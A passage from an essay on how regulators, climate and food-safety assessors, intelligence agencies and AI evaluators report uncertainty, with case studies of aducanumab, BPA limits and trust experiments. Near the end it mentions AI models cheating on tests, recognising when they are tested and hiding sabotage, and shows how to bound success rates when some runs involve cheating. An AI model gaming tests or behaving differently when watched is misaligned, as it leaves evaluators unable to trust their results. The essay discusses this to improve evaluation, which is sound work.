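After an internal council responded unfavourably to ordinary approval in April 2021, the FDA turned to the accelerated pathway. By the committees' account, it spent nine months on ordinary approval and three weeks on the accelerated pathway. It approved the drug on 7 June. In a memo to the advisers' chair that day, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease*, Dunn (2021) wrote that the drug clearly reduced amyloid and that this was reasonably likely to predict a clinical benefit. Axios' *Top FDA officials thought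 scant evidence was enough to approve Alzheimer's drug* (2021) pointed out that the FDA's own 2018 guidance had found "no sufficiently reliable evidence" for that kind of inference.

The agency gave two reasons for its new view. Amyloid reduction was associated with better outcomes in one of the trials, and results from similar drugs in development suggested the same link. The first reason is weak because that trial was EMERGE, whose result was in dispute. Patients in ENGAGE also lost amyloid but did not decline more slowly.

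The decision also concealed how far apart the FDA's experts were. HHS OIG found three camps in the agency's files:

| Position | Who held it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | Office of Biostatistics | The analysis departed from the original plan, and no compelling link connected amyloid to benefit |
| Accelerated approval | Three senior directors | Lower amyloid was reasonably likely to help, and a later trial would check |
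| Ordinary approval | Neuroscience clinical lead and the clinical pharmacology office | EMERGE and other evidence already showed a benefit |

Dunn's memo mentioned "differing viewpoints" but not who held them or why. The public version of the Iraq estimate had hidden its dissenters in the same way. A doctor would interpret an approval differently after learning that the agency's statisticians opposed it.

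Janet Woodcock, then the acting FDA commissioner, called the evidence "very, very solid". According to Citeline's *Woodcock Attributes Aduhelm Approval Controversy To 'Process Problems'*, she said the advisers had not voted on accelerated approval, and suggested that hearing about disagreements within the agency could have influenced them. The advisers had not voted on it because the FDA had not asked them to. Her complaint about their hearing of internal disagreements is strange, since agencies convene outside experts partly to weigh such disagreements.

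Three of the advisers resigned. The original label covered Alzheimer's disease in general, although Biogen had tested the drug only in the early stages. The FDA narrowed the label a month later. The agency gave Biogen until August 2029 to finish a confirmatory trial. In 2022 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, limited coverage to patients in certain studies. Biogen stopped selling the drug and ended the trial in 2024, so the trial will not establish whether the drug worked.

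Lecanemab, which clears amyloid as aducanumab does, received accelerated approval in January 2023, and a confirmatory trial verified its benefit later that year. This makes the FDA's judgement about amyloid look better than it did in 2021, but it does not establish that aducanumab helped anyone, because two drugs with the same effect on a surrogate can differ in their other effects.

### Makena and the years before removal

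The company behind Makena did finish its confirmatory trial. The drug, a form of the hormone progesterone, was meant to prevent premature births in women at risk. The FDA approved it in 2011 because it seemed to reduce births before a given week of pregnancy, a surrogate for healthier babies. The agency's statistical reviewer had wanted a second trial first, but after three rounds of review agreed to leave most of the remaining concerns to a trial after approval.

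That trial failed in 2019. It did not verify a benefit to babies or reproduce the effect on the surrogate. The FDA's advisers then voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal. The agency proposed to withdraw the drug in October 2020, but the manufacturer refused and asked for a hearing, which took place two years later. A second panel voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal, and the FDA removed the drug in April 2023. The drug had been on the market for 12 years, including about four years after the trial failed.

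The 2022 law gives the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. The agency can use it when a company neglects its confirmatory trial, when the trial fails to verify a benefit, when other evidence shows the drug has not been proved safe or effective, or when the company promotes the drug misleadingly. The agency must explain its proposal, hear the company's appeal and take public comments. In its draft guidance, it expects 30 days to be enough for the company to appeal and the public to comment.

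But the law doesn't oblige the agency to act. Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. It received accelerated approval in 2023 because it made patients produce a small version of the protein they lack. Its confirmatory trial missed its main goal. Anbil recounts that in June 2024 the FDA still gave the drug full approval and extended it to more patients, over the objections of three review teams. After two patients who could no longer walk died of liver failure in 2025, the agency added its most serious warning and restricted the drug to patients who could still walk.

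The FDA's 2016 approval of an earlier Duchenne drug, eteplirsen, shows how a doubtful judgement can become a precedent. The agency's reviewers thought the drug raised levels of the same protein too little to be reasonably likely to help. A senior official overruled them, citing patients' lack of alternatives and the risk that the company would run out of money for research. The agency later approved three similar drugs with similar effects. According to HHS OIG, the reviewer of one of them found no clear evidence that it met the standard but felt bound by the earlier decisions. By January 2025 eteplirsen's confirmatory trial, originally due in 2021, had still not shown whether the drug helps patients.

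### How often the surrogate was right

Researchers can check the phrase "reasonably likely" against past approvals, roughly as weather services check a stated chance of rain. Half of the accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021 became full approvals, in a median of 3.2 years, according to an analysis that Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite. But full approval does not always mean that a trial confirmed the benefit, as Elevidys shows.

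*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) compares how often these approvals became full approvals with how often the drugs were shown to benefit patients. It covers 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs for particular uses, granted between 2013 and 2017, with more than five years of follow-up. The FDA had converted 29 (63%) to full approval, companies or the agency had withdrawn ten, and seven were still pending. Only 20 (43%) had shown in a confirmatory trial that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. At least nine conversions therefore rested on other evidence, often another surrogate, such as how long patients lived before the tumour grew.

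The 43% is based on so few cases that its Wilson interval runs from about 30% to 58%. It is also not the share of drugs that work, because a trial can miss a real benefit or never measure it. Still, most people would expect a "reasonably likely" benefit to be confirmed more than 43% of the time. A label that gave the past success rate for similar surrogates would be more informative than the phrase "reasonably likely".

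The policy may still be good even with a success rate below half. The pathway gave patients early access to HIV drugs and to imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one form of leukaemia. Kaltenboeck and colleagues also cite an estimate that accelerated approval of cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life among 911,000 patients by 2022, or about three and a half months each on average. Someone with months to live may sensibly accept odds that a healthy person would refuse. HHS OIG found no comparable concerns about 21 of the 24 approvals it examined, even though it had chosen ten of them because of complaints.

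### A column for doubts

FDA reviewers also record their doubts in a standard benefit-risk table. Its four rows cover the condition, the existing treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks and how to manage them. For each row, the reviewer fills in two columns, headed "Evidence and Uncertainties" and "Conclusions and Reasons". The reviewer therefore has to consider doubts about each topic separately, and a reader can see whether the conclusion takes them into account. But because evidence and uncertainties share a column, readers can miss a short caveat in a long account of the evidence.

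The European Medicines Agency (EMA) gives uncertainty its own column. Its effects table has a row for each important benefit or harm, with the results for the drug and the comparison group, followed by the uncertainties and the strength of the evidence. A simplified version for aducanumab could have looked like this:

| Effect | Result against placebo | Uncertainties and strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
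| Decline in EMERGE | About 22% slower | Stopped early. An identical trial found no benefit. Side effects may have revealed who took the drug. |
| Decline in ENGAGE | About 2% faster | Stopped early. Many patients received less of the effective dose. |
| Amyloid in the brain | Reduced | Good evidence of the reduction. Its link to slower decline is unproven. |

The last row clearly distinguishes a reduction in amyloid from a slower decline. The format also makes it hard to report EMERGE without ENGAGE. However, the EMA's column has no fixed scale, so an assessor can write "limited data" and leave readers to guess how much the limitation matters. An intelligence agency's confidence rating, by contrast, has a scale but often comes without reasons.

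When the FDA "qualifies" a biomarker, it accepts a biological measurement for use in drug development, but only for a stated "context of use". For example, it has qualified total kidney volume, considered with age and kidney function, for selecting trial patients with an inherited kidney disease. That decision did not by itself let a company cite a reduction in kidney volume as evidence that a drug works. To use the measurement for another purpose, a company has to supply evidence for that purpose. The same restriction would help prevent overstatement about AI benchmarks such as GSM8K, whose scores support some claims better than others.

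Negative findings also need a stated context of use. CAST studied people who had had a heart attack six days to two years earlier. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later extended the trial's warning to many other heart conditions without direct evidence. If that is right, some patients may have missed a useful drug because of a result that did not apply to them.

### When the safety test itself is in doubt

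Companies usually test a new drug's safety in animals before giving it to people. These tests are surrogates too, since the animals stand in for patients. In 2006, six healthy men in London received an experimental antibody called TGN1412 at one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. All six suffered organ failure but survived.

In December 2022 Congress made clear that companies could use methods other than animal studies to support a first trial in people. In April 2025 the FDA published its *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies*, which aims to make animal studies the exception within three to five years. It starts with monoclonal antibodies, the class of drugs that includes TGN1412 and aducanumab. The proposed replacements include computer models, human cells grown into miniature organs, and existing safety data from people in other countries.

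The FDA justifies the plan partly with the figure that over 90% of drugs that seem safe and effective in animals never win approval. This is a good reason to doubt animal tests, but it is not the error rate of animal safety tests. Many of these drugs fail because they don't work well enough, not because they are dangerous. The figure also leaves out every drug that animal tests stopped. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate drugs would poison people, and animal tests catch 60 of them without rejecting any safe ones. Human trials of the remaining 940 would reveal the 40 dangerous drugs that the tests missed, or about 4%, but not the 60 they caught. Without the animal tests, 10% of the drugs in human trials would have been dangerous.

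Mistakes in the other direction are even harder to count. If a drug harms rats but would have been safe for people, the company usually abandons it and nobody learns that it would have been safe.

The replacements for animal tests need their own evidence, because if the FDA judged them by how well they agree with animal tests, it would favour methods that repeat those tests' errors. Running old and new tests on the same drugs for a few years would reveal where they disagree, but only results in people can show which test was right.

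## Food-safety and climate assessors and doubts that have no number

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises EU institutions on risks from food, requires its experts to express as many doubts as possible in one probability and to state the rest as conditions on which the conclusion depends. This is more demanding than the European Medicines Agency's uncertainty column, which takes free-form notes. The UN's climate panel is more reluctant than EFSA to use numbers, and generally allows a probability only where the evidence is good enough to support one.

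### EFSA's procedure

*Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) sets out the procedure for all of EFSA's assessments. Experts first define the question precisely enough that a study could, at least in principle, answer it. They replace words such as "safe" and "negligible" because these imply a judgement about acceptable risk that officials should make.

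They then go through every input and method and list the sources of uncertainty, such as missing studies, extrapolation from one setting to another, the choice of statistical model and their own judgement. Routine assessments are quicker because the experts need to look only for doubts that the standard method doesn't already cover. The standard method for chemicals, for example, often divides a dose by 100 to allow for differences between species and among people.

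Next, they estimate the combined effect of the doubts. They use statistics where they have data and their own judgement elsewhere, and a rough upper limit is often enough. Suppose they think there is less than a 10% chance that a food contains over 10 mg/kg of a chemical, and less than a 5% chance that people eat over 0.2 kg of it a day. Intake can exceed 10 × 0.2 = 2 mg a day only if at least one of those limits is wrong, so

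chance that intake exceeds 2 mg a day < 10% + 5% = 15%

This holds even if the two doubts are related, for instance because both figures come from the same poor survey.

The strictest rule is that if experts can't include a doubt in the probability, they may not call it "minor", "large" or "unlikely". An expert who can justify calling a doubt minor knows something about its size and should include it in the probability. For each doubt left out of the probability, the experts report which part of the assessment it affects, its cause, how it affects the result (but not how much), why they couldn't quantify it, what they assumed about it and what could reduce it. The conclusion then depends on those assumptions. If the experts can't rule out any probability from 0 to 100%, they report that the assessment is inconclusive.

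The rule prevents false reassurance, but officials may find the resulting list hard to use, because they can't tell a trivial doubt from a fatal one without an estimate of its size. The rule therefore works best when the list is short.

A companion document, *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019), distinguishes eight ways of expressing uncertainty, from an unqualified conclusion to a full probability distribution, and advises on wording for three levels of reader. Hart and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on what works is limited and that some of their advice rests on judgement. EFSA publishes more than 500 assessments and reports a year but writes news stories or other supporting material for only about a tenth of them. For the rest, a reader without technical training depends on the summary, where the 2018 guidance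 requires a short statement of the overall uncertainty.

### One conclusion about bisphenol A

Bisphenol A (BPA) is a chemical used to make some plastics and the linings of food cans. In 2023 EFSA cut its tolerable daily intake, the amount a person can consume every day for life without appreciable harm, from 4,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight to 0.2. That is a 20,000-fold reduction. Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues (2023), in *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health*, derived the new limit in these steps:

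| Step | Result (ng/kg a day) |
|---|---|
| Find the lowest dose linked to a harmful effect in animals and convert it to a human dose | 8.2 |
| Divide by 2.5 for remaining differences between animals and people, and by 10 for differences among people | 0.33 |
| Divide by 2 for the other uncertainties | 0.16 |
| Round | 0.2 |

The effect in the first row was a rise in mice's Th17 cells, which are immune cells involved in inflammation. The figure 8.2 is the lower end of a confidence interval for the dose that produces a set increase.

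The division by 2 came from the uncertainty analysis. The experts had many doubts. For example, numerous studies had non-standard designs, and some effects seemed to occur at even lower doses, but there was too little data to estimate those doses properly. The experts combined their doubts by judging how probable it was that the lowest estimated dose for any effect seen in animals that is relevant and harmful to people is below 8.2. Their averaged answer was 57 to 73%. The panel considered this high enough to justify an extra factor, and chose 2 so that the lowered dose would cover the experts' median estimate.

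The experts therefore thought there was about an even chance that the most sensitive effect begins below 4.1 ng/kg. The other factors still leave a margin between that dose and the limit. But a more cautious panel might have wanted 90% assurance instead of 50%, and that choice depends on how much protection people should get as well as on science. Rounding offset part of the extra factor. Without that factor, the published limit would presumably have been 0.3, so the whole uncertainty analysis lowered it only to 0.2.

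An average also hides disagreement. Ten experts who all say 65% have the same average as five who say 95% and five who say 35%, but in the second case an official would want to know why the experts disagree. Lambré and colleagues report "substantial differences between experts" on the most influential effects. They also report that individual answers ranged more widely than 57 to 73%, but their summary doesn't give the full range.

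The panel could not put a number on one important doubt. A rise in Th17 cells is an intermediate endpoint, a change that may lead to disease, much like the surrogates that drug regulators use. The panel had no data or guidance for calculating a factor to cover the step from cell counts to disease. The summary explains this without guessing at the size of the problem, as the 2018 rule requires. But it doesn't say which way such a factor would move the limit, and the abstract omits the issue. To follow the rule fully, the panel could have added that the limit of 0.2 assumes no adjustment for this step, and that a study linking cell counts to disease at known doses would test the assumption.

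The panel handled its doubt about exposure better. The European Commission had not asked for new estimates of how much BPA people consume, so the panel used figures from 2015 and warned that they might be out of date. Those figures were 100 to 1,000 times the new limit. Consumption would have had to fall at least a hundredfold to meet the limit, so readers can see why the panel still concluded that BPA in food was a health concern.

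The draft opinion shows how easily people could misread these probabilities. In *Re-evaluation of Bisphenol A (BPA)*, Barat Baviera, Bolognesi and colleagues (2021) thought it "around 90% probable" that no other effect was more sensitive than the one on Th17 cells. They added no extra factor and proposed a limit of 0.04. That 90% can't be compared directly with the experts' later confidence of about 35% in their starting dose, because the draft compared Th17 cells with other effects, whereas the final question covered every relevant effect, including the one on Th17 cells. The starting dose had also risen from 0.93 to 8.2, which made it more likely that the true figure was lower. The final abstract confusingly describes the 57 to 73% as a probability about "other health effects".

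### Two agencies that disagreed in public

EU law requires EFSA and the European Medicines Agency to resolve serious scientific disagreements or publish a joint account of them. In the account of their dispute over BPA, EMA (2023) accepts that Th17 cells increased in mice. The agencies disagreed about whether this was evidence of harm to people. EFSA was willing to infer a link to disease from many studies taken together, even if no single study had demonstrated every step. EMA wanted direct evidence that the increase causes disease. The agencies concluded that they could not agree on a limit because they had different purposes, methods and definitions of an adverse effect.

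Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) set its own limit for BPA at 200 ng/kg, a thousand times higher than EFSA's. It objected that the mice in the key study were healthy, and that their true dose was unclear because they lived in polycarbonate cages, which can release BPA, and ate feed that nobody had tested for BPA. BfR also rejected the study that EFSA used to convert mouse doses to human ones, because that study measured only one or two animals at a time, for one hour instead of 24. BfR thought this problem alone made EFSA's limit 10 to 100 times too low.

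EFSA and BfR also drew different conclusions from drugs that block the Th17 pathway. EFSA pointed to their success against inflammation of the body's linings, while BfR pointed to their failure against several other diseases. Both accounts can be true, and neither establishes that a small rise in Th17 cells makes a healthy person ill.

BfR based its limit on reduced sperm counts in rats. According to *Evaluations by Regulatory bodies since the EFSA 2023 Opinion* (2025), a draft discussion paper for Britain's Committee on Toxicity, BfR used probability distributions for the main uncertainties, including the conversion from animals to people. These uncertainties could move the limit up or down. BfR concluded that its limit would protect 99% of the population with 95% confidence.

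EFSA's extra factor could only lower the limit. Its experts gave a 27 to 43% chance that the true starting dose was above 8.2, but the summary doesn't give the probability that it was 100 times higher, which an official comparing the two limits would need to know. The choice of limit matters in practice because intakes of 100 to 1,000 times EFSA's limit, very roughly 20 to 200 ng/kg a day, would mostly be acceptable under the German one. Someone who knew only that EFSA had divided by 2 for uncertainty could not tell that two competent agencies had set limits a thousandfold apart.

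The joint account with EMA is a good model for reporting such a dispute. It names both sides, separates the facts both accept from the inferences they dispute, and gives each side's reasons.

### The climate panel's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate research for governments. Like the intelligence agencies, it has one scale for confidence and another for likelihood, but firmer rules about when authors may use each. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) bases confidence on two ratings. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, considering its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate agreement as low, medium or high. These ratings support one of five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high", but no formula connects the ratings to the levels,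 and confidence is not a probability.

Authors can derive a likelihood from statistics, models or expert judgement. EFSA adapted its own scale from the panel's, but changed the ranges:

| Term | Climate panel | EFSA |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain (EFSA: almost certain) | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 90–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 66–90% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | 33–66% |
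| Unlikely | 0–33% | 10–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely (EFSA: almost impossible) | 0–1% | 0–1% |

The panel's ranges overlap, so something it calls "likely" could have a probability of 99%. EFSA's "likely" stops at 90%, where "very likely" begins.

Which scale the panel's authors may use depends on how much they know:

| What the authors can establish | What they may state |
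|---|---|
| Very little, or nothing measurable | Ratings of evidence and agreement only |
| The direction of a change | Confidence, if possible |
| Its order of magnitude | Confidence, if possible |
| A range | Likelihood, if possible, and otherwise confidence |
| A probability | Likelihood, provided confidence is high or very high |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution, on the same condition |

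When the panel gives a likelihood without a confidence level, readers should therefore assume that confidence is at least high. The CIA's judgement that a research-related origin of COVID-19 was "more likely" would not normally meet the panel's standard for stating a likelihood, because the CIA had low confidence in it. Mastrandrea and colleagues also forbid authors to use "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows. In practice, author teams for the fifth report interpreted the relation between the two scales in different ways and did not always explain their interpretation.

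EFSA and the climate panel disagree most about how to report weak evidence. The panel describes the evidence without giving a number, while EFSA's experts try to give at least a rough probability. EFSA's approach seems more useful to an official who has to decide soon, because the official would otherwise act on their own implicit probability, and the experts' guess is probably better. The advantage of the panel's approach is that nobody can quote a weakly supported number without its caveats, as people did with the 49-foot flood forecast.

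### How readers interpret the words

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues showed members of the public sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probability each one conveyed. Their largest study, from 2014, had 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers consistently interpreted the panel's terms as closer to 50% than it intended. One sentence said that heat waves would "very likely" become more frequent, which means a probability above 90%. Most participants put it at around 70%, according to Fordham Now, a news site of Budescu's university. If the panel means 95%, a reader who understands 70% sees a 30% chance that the finding is wrong instead of 5%.

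FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that only 27% of about 10,000 participants interpreted the terms as the panel does. The figure rose to 40% when the numerical range appeared beside the word. The ranges doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme terms and made interpretations more alike across languages. The overall rise from 27% to 40% is a smaller improvement than Wintle and colleagues found with the American intelligence scale, although the two studies used different terms and readers.

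Some of the remaining error may come from what readers already believe. In an earlier American experiment, Budescu's team found that interpretations varied with people's ideology and their views on climate change. Sceptical readers may still reject a printed range even when it explains the intended meaning.

Budescu (2016) recommended that the panel print the ranges beside the words and let authors narrow them when the data allow, as in "likely (65–75%)". EFSA's 2018 guidance already requires the range in brackets, but its BPA abstract gives no range when it calls it "Unlikely to Very Unlikely" that the chemical damages DNA directly. On EFSA's 2018 scale those words would mean 5 to 33%, which many readers would find less reassuring than the words.

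The panel recommends terms such as "unlikely" for low-probability outcomes. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) criticises this preference for negative terms over positive ones such as "a small probability". Kent had also worried that officials would dismiss a danger described as "improbable".

### Whether anyone can check the experts

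Precise wording doesn't make a probability correct. Nobody has checked the 57 to 73% probability for BPA against an outcome, and probably nobody will, because no study will directly reveal the lowest harmful dose in people. The figure could be badly wrong even though the panel followed every step of the procedure.

EFSA has several replies to such doubts. Benford and colleagues argue that all scientific assessment requires judgement, even when data are plentiful, because somebody has to choose and interpret the analysis. Experts who think a single probability is too precise can give a range. EFSA also trains its experts, uses structured interviews to counter overconfidence, and records the reasons for each judgement.

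The first reply is a good answer to anyone who wants to leave judgement out, since an assessor who states no probability has usually still made the judgement silently. But it doesn't show that the stated judgements are accurate. Training and structured interviews should help experts reach a figure carefully, but a careful group can still be wrong. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that experts underestimate the uncertainty that comes from an incomplete understanding of the system. They suggest that members write down their own estimates before any discussion.

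They also advise authors to look at how earlier estimates changed. EFSA's limits for BPA have moved a long way:

| Year | Tolerable daily intake (ng/kg) |
|---|---|
| 2006 | 50,000 |
| 2015 (temporary) | 4,000 |
| 2021 (draft) | 0.04 |
| 2023 | 0.2 |

These changes don't all reflect errors, because EFSA had new studies and used new methods. But an official who saw this record beside the latest figure would expect the figure to change again, by much more than a factor of 2.

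EFSA could also test its experts on questions whose answers will become known. For example, before the results of a new study of Th17 cells in mice come out, each expert could state the probability that it will find an increase at a given dose. After a few dozen such forecasts across different chemicals, EFSA could publish how well calibrated the experts were.

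## What the fields share, where AI testing differs, and whether admitting doubt costs trust

A rain forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but EFSA's experts may never learn whether their limit for BPA was right. An AI evaluator is somewhere between the two. How quickly it learns of its errors determines much of what it can borrow from other fields, but other differences matter too:

| | Weather | Intelligence | Drugs | Food safety and climate | AI testing |
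|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often do outcomes reveal errors? | Daily for rain, rarely for record floods | Sometimes, often years later | When a confirmatory trial ends, often years later | Rarely, though new studies move the estimate | Within months for modest claims, almost never for catastrophes |
| Can the thing tested react to the test? | No | Yes, by hiding or deceiving | The drug can't, but patients may guess that they are taking it | No | Yes. Models can cheat or recognise tests, and developers can train for them |
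| How quickly does a result expire? | Hours or days | Days to years | Years | Years | Weeks or months |
| Who writes the public summary? | The forecasters | Officials, often from a secret text | The company drafts the label and the regulator approves it | EFSA writes its own. For climate, scientists draft it and governments approve each line | The evaluator, sometimes with a minister's statement on top or after a developer's review |
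| Do different bodies make the estimate and the decision? | Mostly, since local officials order evacuations | In principle | No, the FDA does both | Yes | In Britain, but not in the EU or under the classified US benchmark |
| What follows a mistake? | A yearly error report, and a survey after a disaster | An inquiry, if the failure is big enough | Withdrawal, sometimes after years | A new limit or a new report | A correction, if the evaluator chooses to publish one |

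### Which practices transfer

An AI evaluator can publish its past errors, as weather services do, because later tests will soon check many of its smaller claims. But AI tests change too quickly for it to base its uncertainty ranges on five years of errors, as the National Hurricane Center does with its forecast cone. A model first completed AISI's simulated company network in April 2026, and by December two newer models were solving a much harder network in every attempt that ran to the end. A five-year record would mostly cover tests that nobody runs any more, so an evaluator has to rely on a short, recent record and treat it as fairly weak evidence.

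Intelligence agencies face the most similar difficulty, because a hostile state may hide what they are looking for. If they find nothing, it may be absent or hidden. An evaluator whose test finds no sabotage faces the same uncertainty. Evaluators could immediately start stating likelihood and confidence separately, with reasons, because this doesn't depend on feedback from outcomes.

Evaluators also have an advantage over spies, because they can rerun the test and measure whether the model noticed it. Drug researchers do something similar when they check whether patients have guessed they are on the drug, as the FDA's statistician suspected in one aducanumab trial. AISI does this kind of check when it measures how well models distinguish tests from real use. Without such a check, a test that finds no problems is weak evidence that there are none.

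Drug labels state the surrogate endpoint right after the approved use, and an evaluator could just as easily name the simulated network right after the success rate. Confirmatory trials suit AI testing poorly because they take too long. Accelerated approvals that became full approvals took a median of 3.2 years to do so, and by then nobody would be using the AI model that was tested. The closest practical equivalent is to treat each finding as valid only for a short time and to retest when the model, its tools or its computing budget changes.

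EFSA's practice of listing unquantified doubts transfers well to AI testing, except for the time it takes. Under the American framework, the government may have a model for only 30 days before trusted partners get it. EFSA's shortcut for routine assessments would help. An evaluator could keep a standing list of doubts about each standard test and spend its time on whatever is unusual about the new model.

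It is harder to say whether evaluators should also make the decisions. A body that has to defend a decision has a motive to understate its doubts about the evidence, as the FDA's handling of dissent over aducanumab suggests. This favours the British arrangement, in which AISI only advises. But an evaluator with no powers may have less to test. AISI depends on developers' goodwill for access to their models, while the European Commission can demand it.

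### How caveats disappear

In all these fields, doubts in the technical text have sometimes failed to reach the people who act on it. The public version of the Iraq estimate omitted the dissents, people in Grand Forks remembered only the 49-foot figure from the flood forecast, the FDA's memo on aducanumab left out who disagreed, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick summarized a table of benchmark scores as "American AI dominates".

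The same thing happened with a British model of minimum alcohol prices, which supporters of the policy cited in Scotland. *Perspectives on econometric modelling to inform policy* reports interviews with people involved in the debate, many of whom thought the model's uncertainties had often not come across. The people who presented the results knew the danger of sounding too certain. One academic didn't expect ministers to say "40 fewer deaths plus or minus 35", but wanted some sign that the figures were estimates.

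Anyone shortening a text will naturally keep a number and drop its caveat, because only the number makes sense on its own. Doubts about method are especially easy to lose. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review that covers official statistics, notes that agencies convey the strength of the underlying evidence through caveats that their audiences may not read.

In 2007 a caveat did reach the person making the decision. Friedman and Zeckhauser recount how Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, briefed President Bush on a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria. Hayden was sure that it was part of a weapons programme, but his analysts could not find the programme's other parts, so he told Bush, "I can only give this to you with low confidence." Bush replied that his policy required an imminent threat and decided not to strike. Because Hayden gave Bush both the judgement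 and the caveat in person, no one in between could drop the caveat.

### Manski's case against "incredible certitude"

Sometimes the analysts never write the caveat. Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, calls this "incredible certitude", meaning exact predictions that rest on stronger assumptions than the analysts can justify. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), he observes that conclusions follow from data plus assumptions, and that stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions that fewer people have reason to believe. He wants analysts to start with assumptions that nearly everyone accepts, report the range of conclusions that follows, and then show how much each further assumption narrows it.

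His approach suits the runs in which AI models cheat. Take the earlier example of a model that attempts a task six times, with two honest successes, two honest failures and two runs in which it cheated. If nobody assumes anything about what it would have done without cheating, then

honest successes / attempts ≤ honest success rate ≤ (honest successes + cheating runs) / attempts

which gives a range from 2/6 to 4/6, or 33% to 67%. With 600 attempts in the same proportions, the confidence interval around each end would shrink, but the range would still run from 33% to 67%, because its width is simply the share of runs with cheating. Manski calls this situation partial identification, and he argues that such problems often matter more than sampling error.

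Manski's main example of false certainty is the Congressional Budget Office, which predicts what American legislation will cost. In March 2010 it told Congress in a 25-page letter that President Obama's health reforms would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years, and gave no margin of error. For the following decade it offered only "a broad range", because too much could change. Manski points out that the first ten years were uncertain too. The insurance provisions alone were predicted to cost $940 billion, so a 15% overrun, with nothing else changed, would have wiped out the whole saving.

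He names several other bad habits, some of which appear in AI testing. "Dueling certitudes" are contradictory findings that each side states without doubt, such as DeepSeek's implied lag of two months and CAISI's of eight. "Wishful extrapolation" would describe treating a success rate on one simulated network as a success rate against companies.

A range that rests on few assumptions may be too wide to use, as it would have been for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. But Manski doesn't tell analysts to report only that range, and METR's three separate estimates, each with its own rule for handling cheating, are close to what he recommends.

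### What experiments show about trust

Many officials and scientists don't disclose their doubts because they expect people to trust them less if they do. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), using four online experiments with 4,249 people in total and a fifth experiment on the BBC News website.

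In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only a figure, for example 1,484,000 unemployed. A second group also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third read instead that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone rated how uncertain the number seemed and how much they trusted it and the people who wrote the report. Later experiments varied the width of the range, the wording and the topic.

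The table pools the results of all four experiments. It gives the difference from the group that saw no uncertainty, in standard deviations:

| | Numerical range | Statement in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in its source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

An effect of 0.15 is small. In a random pair of readers, one shown no uncertainty and the other shown a range, the first would trust the number more about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. If the second reader saw the uncertainty stated in words instead, the figure would be about 65%. People ought to trust an uncertain number less, so an evaluator should care most about trust in the source, and a range had practically no effect on that.

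Adding only the word "estimated" had no effect on trust, but readers didn't notice any uncertainty either. Doubling or halving the range barely changed how uncertain the number seemed, so readers noticed the doubt but not its size. Readers like these might treat a success rate of 11% to 60% much like one of 22% to 40%. AISI's statement that it "cannot say for sure" resembles the wording that reduced trust the most, because it admits doubt without quantifying it.

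Among 1,531 readers surveyed about a real unemployment article on the BBC site, those who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" found the figure slightly more uncertain than those who saw no range did, but trusted it and the statisticians about as much. These readers had volunteered and already thought well of the statisticians, so a more suspicious audience might react differently.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants were told that 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, with or without a range of 10% to 34%. On a seven-point scale, the range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 points, and a statement of uncertainty in words reduced it by 0.26. Only the statement in words clearly reduced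 trust in the source, by 0.12. In a second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, a range made no significant difference to trust for either current or predicted deaths.

Neither of these studies found that candour increases trust, and some evidence suggests it can reduce it. In an experiment cited by Kerr and colleagues, people who saw predicted COVID-19 deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists generally. An average effect near zero may also hide opposite reactions. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) found that stating uncertainty lowered trust among people who already agreed with the evidence and raised it among those who didn't. In van der Bles's experiment on migration figures, by contrast, prior attitudes made no difference to how people reacted. If Dries and colleagues are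 right, stating uncertainty in a warning about a dangerous model would make the warning somewhat less convincing to officials who were already worried and somewhat more convincing to sceptics.

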